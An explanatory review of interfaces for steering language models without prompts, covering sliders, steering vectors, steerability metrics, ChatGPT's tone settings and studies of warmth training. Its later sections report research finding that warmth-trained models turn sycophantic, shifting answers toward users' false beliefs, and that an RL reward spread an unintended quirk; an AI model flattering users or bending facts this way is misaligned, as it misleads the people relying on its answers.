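# Interfaces for telling AI models what you want without writing a prompt

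## Why preferences are hard to put into a prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. People steer these models mostly by free-text prompting, which means typing instructions in ordinary language, such as "make it shorter" or "sound less formal." A preference control is any other way for a user to tell a model how to behave, such as a slider for warmth, a menu of styles, a stored record of someone's tastes or a written list of principles. The case for building these controls rests on the problems with free-text prompting.

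*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing study in which one participant wanted a text cut to half its length, but the model cut it to a fifth. The participant said, "I can only add more degree adverbs and try to move it back."

Length is easier to specify than warmth, formality or humour because it has a unit, so a user can type a word count. The model here was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a stronger one might well have come close to half the length on the first attempt. But a better model still wouldn't give users a unit for the other three qualities. People also often don't know what to ask for, and once they have asked for several things, they can't easily tell which of their words caused which change in the output.

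### Knowing what to ask for

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The model will produce a toast, but the user may have needed details that the prompt leaves out, such as five heartwarming minutes for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. Somebody writing the toast by hand works out along the way whether it should be funny or mention golf, but to prompt a model they have to work this out beforehand, by imagining the writing. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a user's first intention and a prompt that will get a good result.

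They find three gaps in it. The capability gap concerns how to set up the task so that the model can do it, such as deciding which details to keep when cutting two pages to one. The instruction gap concerns wording, since slight changes in a prompt could produce very different outputs. That complaint dates from 2023 and is probably the most dated part of the diagnosis. The intentionality gap appears when the user has to judge the output. A user who never pictured what a good toast would sound like has nothing to compare the model's version with, and struggles to say whether the model could do better, or how.

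Designers of older software could mostly ignore this difficulty, because a person who clicks the Bold button has already decided to make text bold. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, choosing an action, carrying it out, and then perceiving, interpreting and judging the result. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that research on interfaces tended to take the second stage, forming an intention, as given.

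Users can often make up for an imperfect prompt by reading the draft, saying what's wrong with it, and repeating. But each new draft takes time to read, and people tend to fixate on the first version they see, polishing it instead of considering something quite different. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that the users with the vaguest intentions fixate the most.

Research on decision-making gives a deeper reason for the difficulty. The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) argued in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them, whereas older theories assumed that the questions merely reveal existing preferences. Simon and colleagues (2008) recount a comparison common in this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. The main evidence for this view is the preference reversal. When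 people consider two gambles, one likely to pay a little and one with a small chance of paying a lot, many choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Choosing and pricing are both ways of saying which gamble is worth more, so a person with a settled preference should favor the same gamble each time.

If that is right, better models will solve less of the problem than one might hope. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls for work on both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better. A model that understands its user better can interpret a badly worded preference, but it can't recover one the user hasn't formed yet. It might guess well or offer some options, but the user still has to react to them.

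Recognition over recall is an old idea in interface design. It means letting people choose what they want from visible options instead of making them retrieve it from memory. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies this idea to writing. The program generates several answers to a user's prompt, finds the main dimensions along which their style differs, and shows these dimensions as sliders. In a study, 16 people each tried both DimSteer and plain prompting. They rated the suggested dimensions as useful, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt.

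That number is striking for a small study, although it rests on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. It is also somewhat worrying, because if people form preferences from the options they see, whoever chooses the options influences the preferences. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) warned in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that users who come to think in an interface's terms may never form some intentions at all. For example, a writer who sees sliders for a letter's warmth and directness will think about those qualities, but perhaps not about whether to send the letter.

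### Saying how much

Even users who know what to change can have trouble saying by how much. Hutchins and colleagues described a gulf of execution, between a person's goals and the commands a machine accepts, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the machine displays and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been met. Designers narrow the gulf of execution by making commands match the way people already think about the task.

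Ben Shneiderman's favourite illustration of direct manipulation was driving. To turn left, a driver rotates the wheel to the left, watches the scene change through the windshield and corrects. In *Direct Manipulation*, Shneiderman (1983) complained that much office software of the time worked like a car whose driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES, then type a second command to find out where the car was pointing. In Shneiderman's account of direct manipulation, users act on an object that stays in view instead of describing the action in words. Physical actions or labelled buttons replace command syntax, and each step is small, quick and reversible, with an effect that shows at once. Beginners can start with a few commands and learn the rest gradually.

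By this standard, a chatbot user who types "more concise" and then "not that concise" is worse off than the driver with the keyboard, who can at least give a number, such as 30 degrees. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of the 12 participants described moments when they couldn't convey how much of a quality they wanted by prompting alone.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where this difficulty belongs. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution because users can state what they intend instead of learning commands. Zhang and colleagues place unclear preferences and vague modifiers in that gulf. The two views can be reconciled, since it is easy to type a request for a more formal letter but hard to ask for one that is only slightly more formal than the last.

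A slider doesn't supply the missing unit either. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study had to push a slider for a quality such as "professional" to its maximum to find the boundary before the middle positions meant anything. A slider does give the user a position to return to and allows smaller adjustments than an adverb does. But it may lack the speed that Shneiderman thought essential. In Mallavarapu and Gu's prototype, a new draft took about 15 seconds on average to appear after someone moved a slider.

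### Telling which words caused which change

The gulf of evaluation is the work a person has to do to interpret a result. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising but has a gauge that shows only the current level. The person has to watch the gauge for a while and subtract one reading from another to find the rate. A second gauge that showed the rate would remove that work.

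Chat interfaces show the user each new draft but not how each instruction affected it. Someone types "friendlier" and gets a draft that may differ from the old one in forty places. Some of the differences come from the new word, but others may come from an instruction three turns earlier, or from chance, because a model picks its words by probability and the same prompt can produce many different texts. Zhang and colleagues observe that as instructions pile up, the conversation grows long, and users find it hard to compare versions or trace a difference to a particular request. One of their participants, using a display of each instruction's influence, learned that the part of the prompt emphasising the writer's contributions was working against the part demanding factual accuracy.

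Without such a display, people make up their own explanations. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they tried, and often failed, to design prompts. Mallavarapu and Gu, summarising that work, describe brittle strategies and folk theories about how the model behaves. This makes the other problems worse, because a user who draws the wrong lesson from one draft will type the wrong correction into the next.

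### What typing does well

Free text still has advantages as an interface. Users can ask for things no designer would have thought to provide a button for, such as rewriting an appliance's installation instructions so that a five-year-old can follow them. They can also start without learning any syntax, although prompting well takes practice.

Language is also good at things that pointing and dragging handle badly. Hutchins and colleagues, who were sympathetic to direct manipulation, listed its weaknesses: repetitive operations, variables, precise movements, and the difference between one object and a whole class of objects. They wrote that giving up conversation means giving up descriptions, and that "there is great power in descriptions". For example, the instruction "never use exclamation marks in emails to clients, unless they used one first" covers emails that nobody has written yet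 and includes an exception. It takes one line to type, but expressing it with switches would require a strange panel of them.

Eight of the 12 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where controls only added something to think about. Five went back to typing when none of the controls covered the quality they wanted. All 12 used language models every day, so they were already practiced at prompting, and newcomers might have different preferences. Still, the result fits the theory, because users who know the answer they want from a simple task have little to envision and nothing to adjust by degree.

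### Where a setting can act

A control on the screen works only by changing how the model produces text. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in the text so far and computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network's computations also depend on its weights, which are numbers fixed by training. A setting can act at four places in this process.

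The simplest way for an interface to pass on a user's preference is to add it to the text sent to the model. A button marked "shorter" can add a sentence to the prompt, and a slider can add a phrase such as "formality: 2/7". Zhang and colleagues call this the most common approach in research on interfaces. It works with any model that accepts text. But the number is only more text in the prompt, so the model won't necessarily treat 4 as twice as formal as 2.

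A program can also change the probabilities of the next word. Zhang and colleagues' method computes them with and without a phrase such as "friendly" in the prompt, then multiplies the difference between their logarithms by a number the user sets. At 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it acts roughly as if the user had typed it, and above 1 its effect grows. They used an open model because the program needs access to the model's probabilities.

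A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that a program adds during generation to strengthen or weaken a trait. Developers can find one by comparing the activations for pairs of examples, one showing the trait and the other its opposite. If $h$ stands for the activations at some layer and $v$ for the vector, the program replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A slider often sets $\alpha$.

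Finally, developers can train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, or train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. This can give strong control, but it usually requires selected data and advance preparation, so it works better for qualities the developers foresaw than for a phrase the user has just thought of.

Some controls can work in more than one place. A preference profile is a stored record of a user's preferences that the model consults across conversations, and a program can paste it into the prompt. A constitution is a written list of principles that people ask or train a model to follow, so it can work through the prompt or the model's weights.

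### Usability, expressiveness and faithfulness

These controls differ so much that comparing them requires common criteria. Usability is how easily people can find, understand and operate a control. Expressiveness is how wide a range of preferences people can express with it, and how finely. Faithfulness is how closely the model's output matches what the user meant by the setting.

A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hutchins and colleagues compared the piano with the violin. The piano is more direct for playing a middle C, because it has a key for that note, while the violin is more direct for vibrato but allows endless wrong notes. Faraji, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, found something similar among 20 educators who drafted course outlines with three interfaces. On a standard usability questionnaire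 scored out of 100, an interface with ready-made command buttons averaged 86.75, one in which the educators wrote and saved their own commands averaged 70.75, and a copy of ChatGPT averaged 69.00. The last two scores were too close to count as different. Participants liked the flexibility of writing their own commands but found it harder to learn. The buttons had an advantage, though, because experts had chosen them for this kind of work, and the usability scores don't measure whether the outlines were better.

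Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because it compares the output with a preference the user may have formed only on seeing that output. Two kinds of failure are clear enough that researchers have formal measures for them. Miscalibration is too much or too little change in the direction the user asked for, as when the user asks for half and gets a fifth. A side effect is a change in a property the user did not ask to change, as when a letter made warmer also doubles in length.

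## How to measure whether a model did what was meant

To measure miscalibration and side effects, researchers need numbers for three texts: the one the user started with, the one the user wanted and the one the model produced. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats each text as a point in a space whose axes are properties of text, such as reading difficulty and formality. Each axis runs from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high).

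### Three numbers for one rewrite

Call the source text $z_0$, the user's goal $z^*$ and the model's output $\hat{z}$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the output:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$$

This distance doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. Chang and colleagues therefore split the error $z^* - \hat{z}$ into a part that lies along the requested change, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_{\perp}$. They then divide each part by the size of a movement:

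$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the change the user requested. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the sideways error as a share of the change the model made. Zero is the best score on all three measures.

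Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. On the scale that Chang and colleagues use, this raises the difficulty from about a sixth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level in American schools. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5, which is about eighth-grade level, and a formality of 0.8, which is a good deal more formal than the original.

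The output misses the goal by 0.2 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.36$. The user requested a change of 0.4 and the model stopped 0.2 short, which gives a miscalibration of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unwanted change in formality is 0.3, and the text moved 0.36 in total, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. (The error and the total movement are both 0.36 only because the model went exactly halfway.)

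Orthogonality is a share, so it can mislead when read alone. If the model had reached the full 0.7 in difficulty with the same jump in formality, orthogonality would fall to 0.6, although the side effect would be just as large. A rewrite that left difficulty unchanged and raised formality by an unnoticeable 0.02 would score 1, the worst possible.

When a user requests several changes at once, orthogonality doesn't distinguish side effects from errors in the proportions of the requested changes. Suppose a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality, and the model makes the first change perfectly, ignores the second and alters nothing else. Orthogonality is 0.71 because the text moved at an angle to the requested direction, even though there were no side effects.

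### Results for models from 2025 and earlier

Chang and colleagues chose four properties that fixed formulas can compute: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and word count. They took 64 source texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, and set 32 goals for each, making 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four properties. They spread the goals evenly across the range of possible goals, so that a rare request like "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one.

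A template turned each goal into a prompt, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no adverb in between. Each prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else. Because each wording covers a range, Chang and colleagues sorted goals and outputs into the same ranges before scoring them.

The largest Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen outputs. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, reached 0.429. Larger models were better at getting amounts right, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Size improved orthogonality much less, and the best median of any model on a single attempt was still 0.718, from Llama 3.3.

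Some of that 0.718 may come from the mixing problem above, but Chang and colleagues also have cleaner evidence of side effects. When they asked Llama 3.3 for harder texts without specifying formality, the texts tended to become more formal as well. The model's median error was also higher when the prompt asked for difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when it asked for them to move together (0.404). Someone with a slider for each property would have some trouble changing one independently of the other.

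Better prompts fixed only part of this. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific editing advice and removing the instruction to leave everything else unchanged cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every wording.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one closest to the goal, worked better. With four attempts, the same small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. So the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. Each further doubling of N, up to the 128 that Chang and colleagues tested, lowered the median by at most 0.031. The method also requires a formula for the distance to the goal, and no agreed formula exists for a quality like warmth.

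Chang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives a score for each and learns to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler task with only two properties, difficulty and formality, and one requested change at a time. The figures below are means on that task, so they can't be compared with the medians above.

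| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from better calibration. But the untrained model copied the source text in 135 of 1,024 cases, which it stopped doing after training. A copy has no side effects, so those cases made the untrained model's side-effect score look better than it should.

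Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly removed the gap in orthogonality between requests that move difficulty and formality together and requests that move them apart. The gap narrowed mostly because scores got worse on the easy requests, which move the two together, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for the hard requests barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

### Measurements from 2026

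Studies of newer models use different tasks and scores, so their figures aren't directly comparable with this series. But they suggest that both failures persist beyond the models Chang and colleagues tested.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked models for passages at one of five reading levels, most of which span two school grades. In results from September 2026, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the right level 31.6% of the time with a single prompt, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 21.1% of the time. All three are small, cheap models, and each was tested on 38 passages.

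Zhou and colleagues then put the model in a loop with ordinary code. The code measured the reading level, the model edited words or sentences, and the code kept an edit only if it brought the text closer to the target without losing too many of the original names, numbers and keywords. The hit rate rose to between 92.5% and 98.8%, usually within two rounds. As they point out, the loop optimises the same formula that decides success, so the result doesn't show that people would find the passages easier or harder.

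Their content check has a gap too, since it catches facts that disappear but not facts that change. This may matter more with better models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examined the damage that builds up over repeated edits. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage with GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the rest was content the model had altered wrongly, which a count of surviving names and numbers is likely to miss.

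Adverbs of degree are an unreliable way to tell a model how much to change something. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of a team's time spent on innovation, using ten adverbs from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten adverbs produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "moderately" led to 45%. When the prompt stated the current share, that number usually affected the answer more than the adverb did. At a current share of 75%, all ten adverbs led to 80%. When the prompt gave an exact number instead of an adverb, the model returned that number.

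This complicates the miscalibration scores of Chang and colleagues, who concede that a model may interpret "slightly" and "much" differently than they do. A model has no access to their definition of "much", which is more than half of a scale built from a particular collection of texts. Some of the measured miscalibration therefore comes from differing definitions, which a control could avoid by sending a number for a property with a real unit.

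Asking a model to preserve existing code can reduce unnecessary edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Models often rewrote far more than that. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix one bug that needed a one-line change. Averaged over 50 model settings, unnecessary editing was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function's length. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it to 0.131. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while the request made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

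Such an instruction helped here but did little for Chang and colleagues, perhaps because newer models follow it better. Code is also easier to edit without changing anything else, because a bug sits on one line and the other lines can stay as they are. In prose, the same words determine both how hard a text is to read and how formal it sounds, so changing one can change the other.

Style words still interfere with one another. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, gave GPT-5 mini and two small open models one style word at a time, and a judge model compared each answer with one written without the word. Answers written to be concise won on expertise only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Asking Llama 3 to be expert as well as concise raised its win rate on expertise from 28% to 71% but lowered its win rate on conciseness from 81% to 48%, so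 its answers were no longer more concise than ordinary ones.

It's debatable whether all of this counts as a side effect. A shorter answer has less room to show expertise, and a user who asks for brevity may accept that. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that "unintended" is subjective.

The score also depends on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested goals at three levels, from a general one such as enthusiasm down to a specific one such as using the word "hooray". With Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, prompting scored around 3 out of 4 at every level. One common kind of steering vector scored 2.76 on general goals and 0.07 on specific ones. A study that tested only general goals would have made the two methods look about equally faithful.

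### Finding out what a real user meant

In all these experiments, researchers know the goal because they set it. They can't directly observe a real user's goal, and the work on constructed preferences suggests that the user may not have fully formed it.

Formula scores can also differ from readers' judgments of how a text has changed. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a much more informal version of a news story about a talent-show judge, with nothing else changed. The trained model rewrote it as breathless gossip. The formality score, which depends on the mix of parts of speech, fell as requested. But the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading-difficulty score from grade 9.9 to 12.6. By these measures, the rewrite had a clear side effect, but many readers would probably find the gossip easier to read, and also feel that it had gone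 well past "informal".

Researchers have several substitutes for knowing what a user wants. One is to show people a finished text and ask them to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues' widget study also gave people set targets. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) takes the target from the model's own outputs. Since the model has already produced the target, a failure means that the user couldn't get the model to produce it, rather than that the model was unable to.

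In a study of language models, 62 people saw a rewritten news headline and had five attempts at prompting a model to write it. Their prompts couldn't include any words that the rewrite had added to the original. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other people judged the results and were very satisfied 17% of the time. The last attempt was closer to the target headline than the first only about half the time, as expected by chance.

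A fixed target makes scoring simple, but people who can see the finished headline skip the hardest part of the job, which is imagining what they want. They also can't change their minds when they see something better. The scoring is stricter than most real use, where several different headlines might be acceptable. People who try repeatedly can also get closer by luck. In a larger study of image generators, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any image. With the same number of attempts, the model achieved 52% of the improvement that people did.

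Another substitute is to have people rate their preferences beforehand, such as how much they prefer luxury to budget travel, and then compare the ratings with the settings they choose or the answers they get. The preferences are then at least the users' own. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), which studied controls for such preferences, found that the preference expressed in a model's answers closely tracked the steering strength. This shows that the control moved the answers in the right direction, but only the users' own ratings can show whether it moved them by the right amount. A general rating may still be wrong for a particular occasion, since someone who usually travels cheaply may want a good hotel for an anniversary.

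Model judges are much cheaper and look very good on some tests. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) compared a judge with nine computer science graduate students, who read a user's profile and picked the more personalised and useful of two answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the students 90% of the time. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) instead compared judges with the users themselves, who had received personalised research reports. Four judge models saw the same context as the users, along with six examples, but were no better at predicting which outputs the users liked than a program that always gives the most common answer.

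These results can both be right. The students and the judge were outsiders reading a profile, and they could agree on which answer suited the profile without knowing whether it suited the person. The second comparison matters more for faithfulness.

Judges can also reward the appearance of personalisation. In *APM* (2026), telling Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, while giving it no information about the user, raised its personalisation score from a judge by 369%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that several open models, used as judges, gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned something about the user, while human annotators had little preference either way. GPT-5.4 was close to the humans, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such answers lower scores. A preference profile could therefore look more or less faithful depending on which model judges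 it.

The most direct method is to ask users whether they are satisfied. Their answers can reflect preferences they formed only after seeing the output, which a fixed target or an earlier rating would miss. But satisfaction also depends on things other than the setting's effect. Even if a slider did nothing, someone may be pleased because the answer is well written or because they had a slider to move. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which buttons that only appeared to regulate people's social media content increased their feelings of control and trust.

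Some interface studies compare a working system with a sham one. For a preference control, that could mean giving some users a slider that isn't connected to anything. If those users are as satisfied as everyone else, the ratings are weak evidence of whether the model did what users meant.

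## Preset styles and settings in consumer chatbots

Chatbot users are most likely to come across preference controls in the settings menu. ChatGPT's menu has four settings that OpenAI calls Characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. OpenAI added them on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, when some users were complaining about the tone of its new model, GPT-5.2. GPT-5 had drawn a bigger outcry earlier that year from people who found it less friendly than GPT-4o, the model it replaced.

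Users can set each Characteristic to more, default or less. Some reports, including one by Nerdschalk, called these settings sliders, but the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* was disappointed not to get sliders. The four Characteristics adjust a base style, which the user picks from a separate list. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) listed seven base styles in October: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical.

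A help page, OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, gives these descriptions of the four settings:

| Setting | More | Less | What "less" should preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Kinder, more sincere, friendly | Emotionally neutral | Length and completeness |
| Enthusiasm | More excitement and curiosity | Calmer, more objective | Length and completeness |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | Mostly paragraphs | Not stated |
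| Emoji | Slightly more | Few in casual replies, none in informational ones | Completeness |

OpenAI makes no such promise about length or completeness for "more". In its own examples, which all give tips for a job interview, the low-warmth answer recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. The high-warmth answer is about as long but mentions neither, and it opens with "You've got this." These are only illustrations, but a reader preparing for an interview would learn more from the colder answer.

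The base styles raise a similar problem. OpenAI states that they affect how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. But in OpenAI's sample replies to someone who asks whether they're overthinking an unanswered message, ChatGPT tells the person that they probably are in the Friendly, Professional and Candid styles, and that they can't conclude anything without more data in the Efficient style. A user who chose Efficient only for its tone would also get a different, arguably better, answer.

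Anthropic added preset styles to Claude in November 2024, including Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create their own from writing samples. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and others. Users can adapt all of them, but only some have permanent settings, while others depend more on instructions, projects or well-written prompts.

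### How a preset reaches the model

OpenAI's help pages don't explain how a Characteristic changes the model's output. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* says the settings are probably an extension of custom instructions, which a user saves once for all chats. If so, choosing "less" for warmth adds a sentence or two to the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation and users don't normally see.

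*PersonaFactory* (2026), a research project, shows what such text might look like. It adds a block to the system prompt at every turn, with fields for warmth, jargon, certainty, emoji and other qualities. The block tells the model to keep every fact the answer needs and to put the user's explicit requests about tone or length ahead of the style. ChatGPT has a similar order of priority, at least in its effects. OpenAI warns that a saved memory asking for serious answers, or an instruction in the conversation, may override a playful base style.

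OpenAI has disclosed more about one base style, Nerdy, because it went wrong. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to Nerdy. The style combined a system prompt describing the model as a playful, nerdy mentor with a reward during reinforcement learning, meant to make the model better at following that prompt. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

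The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. As the model used such words more under the Nerdy prompt during training, it also used them more without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy style, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

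A preset can therefore have side effects on people who never chose it. Goblins are easy to notice and fairly harmless, but if a reward for a friendly style taught a model to agree with people a little more often, a similar side effect would be much harder to spot. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trains models on the Characteristics as it did on Nerdy. In LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the MIT researcher Raphaël Raux complains more broadly that developers disclose little about how they adjust their models' tendency to flatter and agree.

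### What the menu can't express

Four settings with three positions each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and seven base styles raise the total to 567. Headers and emoji account for much of that total. Only warmth and enthusiasm deal directly with tone, and together they have nine combinations. Some of the 567 combinations may also be hard to tell apart, like several of Tabach's adverbs of degree.

Many ordinary preferences have no setting. The help page mentions brevity among the things a user can adjust, but no Characteristic controls length. A user who wants short answers can pick Efficient, but that also makes them plain and direct, so someone who wants short and playful answers has to type the request. There is also no setting for reading level, technical vocabulary, how readily the model admits uncertainty, or how hard it pushes back when the user is wrong. Setting warmth to "Less" does not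 necessarily produce more pushback, because a model can agree with a bad plan in a neutral tone.

The settings also apply to every chat, so users can't choose a style for only some situations. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to people's tastes, includes people who want bluntness only in critiques, and others who want formal language at work and a relaxed style elsewhere. TechRadar's reviewer found within a weekend that they wanted one personality for data analysis and another for idle conversation.

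ChatGPT's base styles shape how it talks to the user, but not necessarily what it writes on the user's behalf, such as emails, code and résumés. Users can't edit this built-in exception. It seems sensible, since few people who enjoy a sarcastic assistant want sarcasm in their cover letters. But someone who picks Friendly in the hope of sending friendlier emails may see no change in them.

The positions are also relative to the default, which can change whenever OpenAI releases a model, as the complaints about GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 showed. A user who found the right level of warmth in one model cannot carry it over to the next, because answers with the same "more" setting may sound different.

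### Whether the settings do what they claim

Most published tests of the Characteristics are reviewers' trials. TechRadar's reviewer reported that the settings worked exactly as promised, based on a few replies about Christmas. The reviewer changed the base style along with warmth and enthusiasm, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The reply with a Professional style and reduced warmth still described feeling organised as a small victory worth enjoying.

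*Vibe Check* (2025) is a more careful test of similar controls. It used prompts to set levels of five personality traits in ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the models showed the intended level between 83.3% and 96.5% of the time. This suggests that a menu with three positions could work, although the study's prompts contained detailed lists of stylistic cues, and OpenAI's prompts may be shorter.

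Judge models disagree about tone, though, much as they do about personalisation. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used a Gemini judge and a Claude judge to rate how strongly several OpenAI models showed various traits. The Gemini judge gave one model 0.03 for casual language, while the Claude judge gave it 0.63. Their scores differed by up to 0.30 for friendliness and 0.27 for enthusiasm.

### Whether a warmer model is less accurate

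Even if the warmth setting makes ChatGPT sound warmer, it could have the unwanted side effect of changing the facts along with the tone. The MIT group that includes Raux distinguishes verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer towards what the user believes. Someone who asks for more warmth may welcome some flattery and reassurance but has not asked the model to change its answers to match their beliefs.

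In the largest study of this, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers, and asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

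The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for the smallest model's knowledge score, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Most importantly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above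 the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth, rather than the training itself, caused the additional errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that training models to be warm is the main reason they become less accurate. They trained three small models on conversations from the same source, using either warm answers or the original ones. Training on the original answers often lowered performance as much as training on the warm ones, or more. A small DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original answers and to 0.59 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame most of the decline on the training data, long chats that look little like test questions.

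The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about ten times as many conversations as the cold-training check, which used much larger models. Small models trained on a lot of loosely relevant text may forget more, which would hide any effect of tone.

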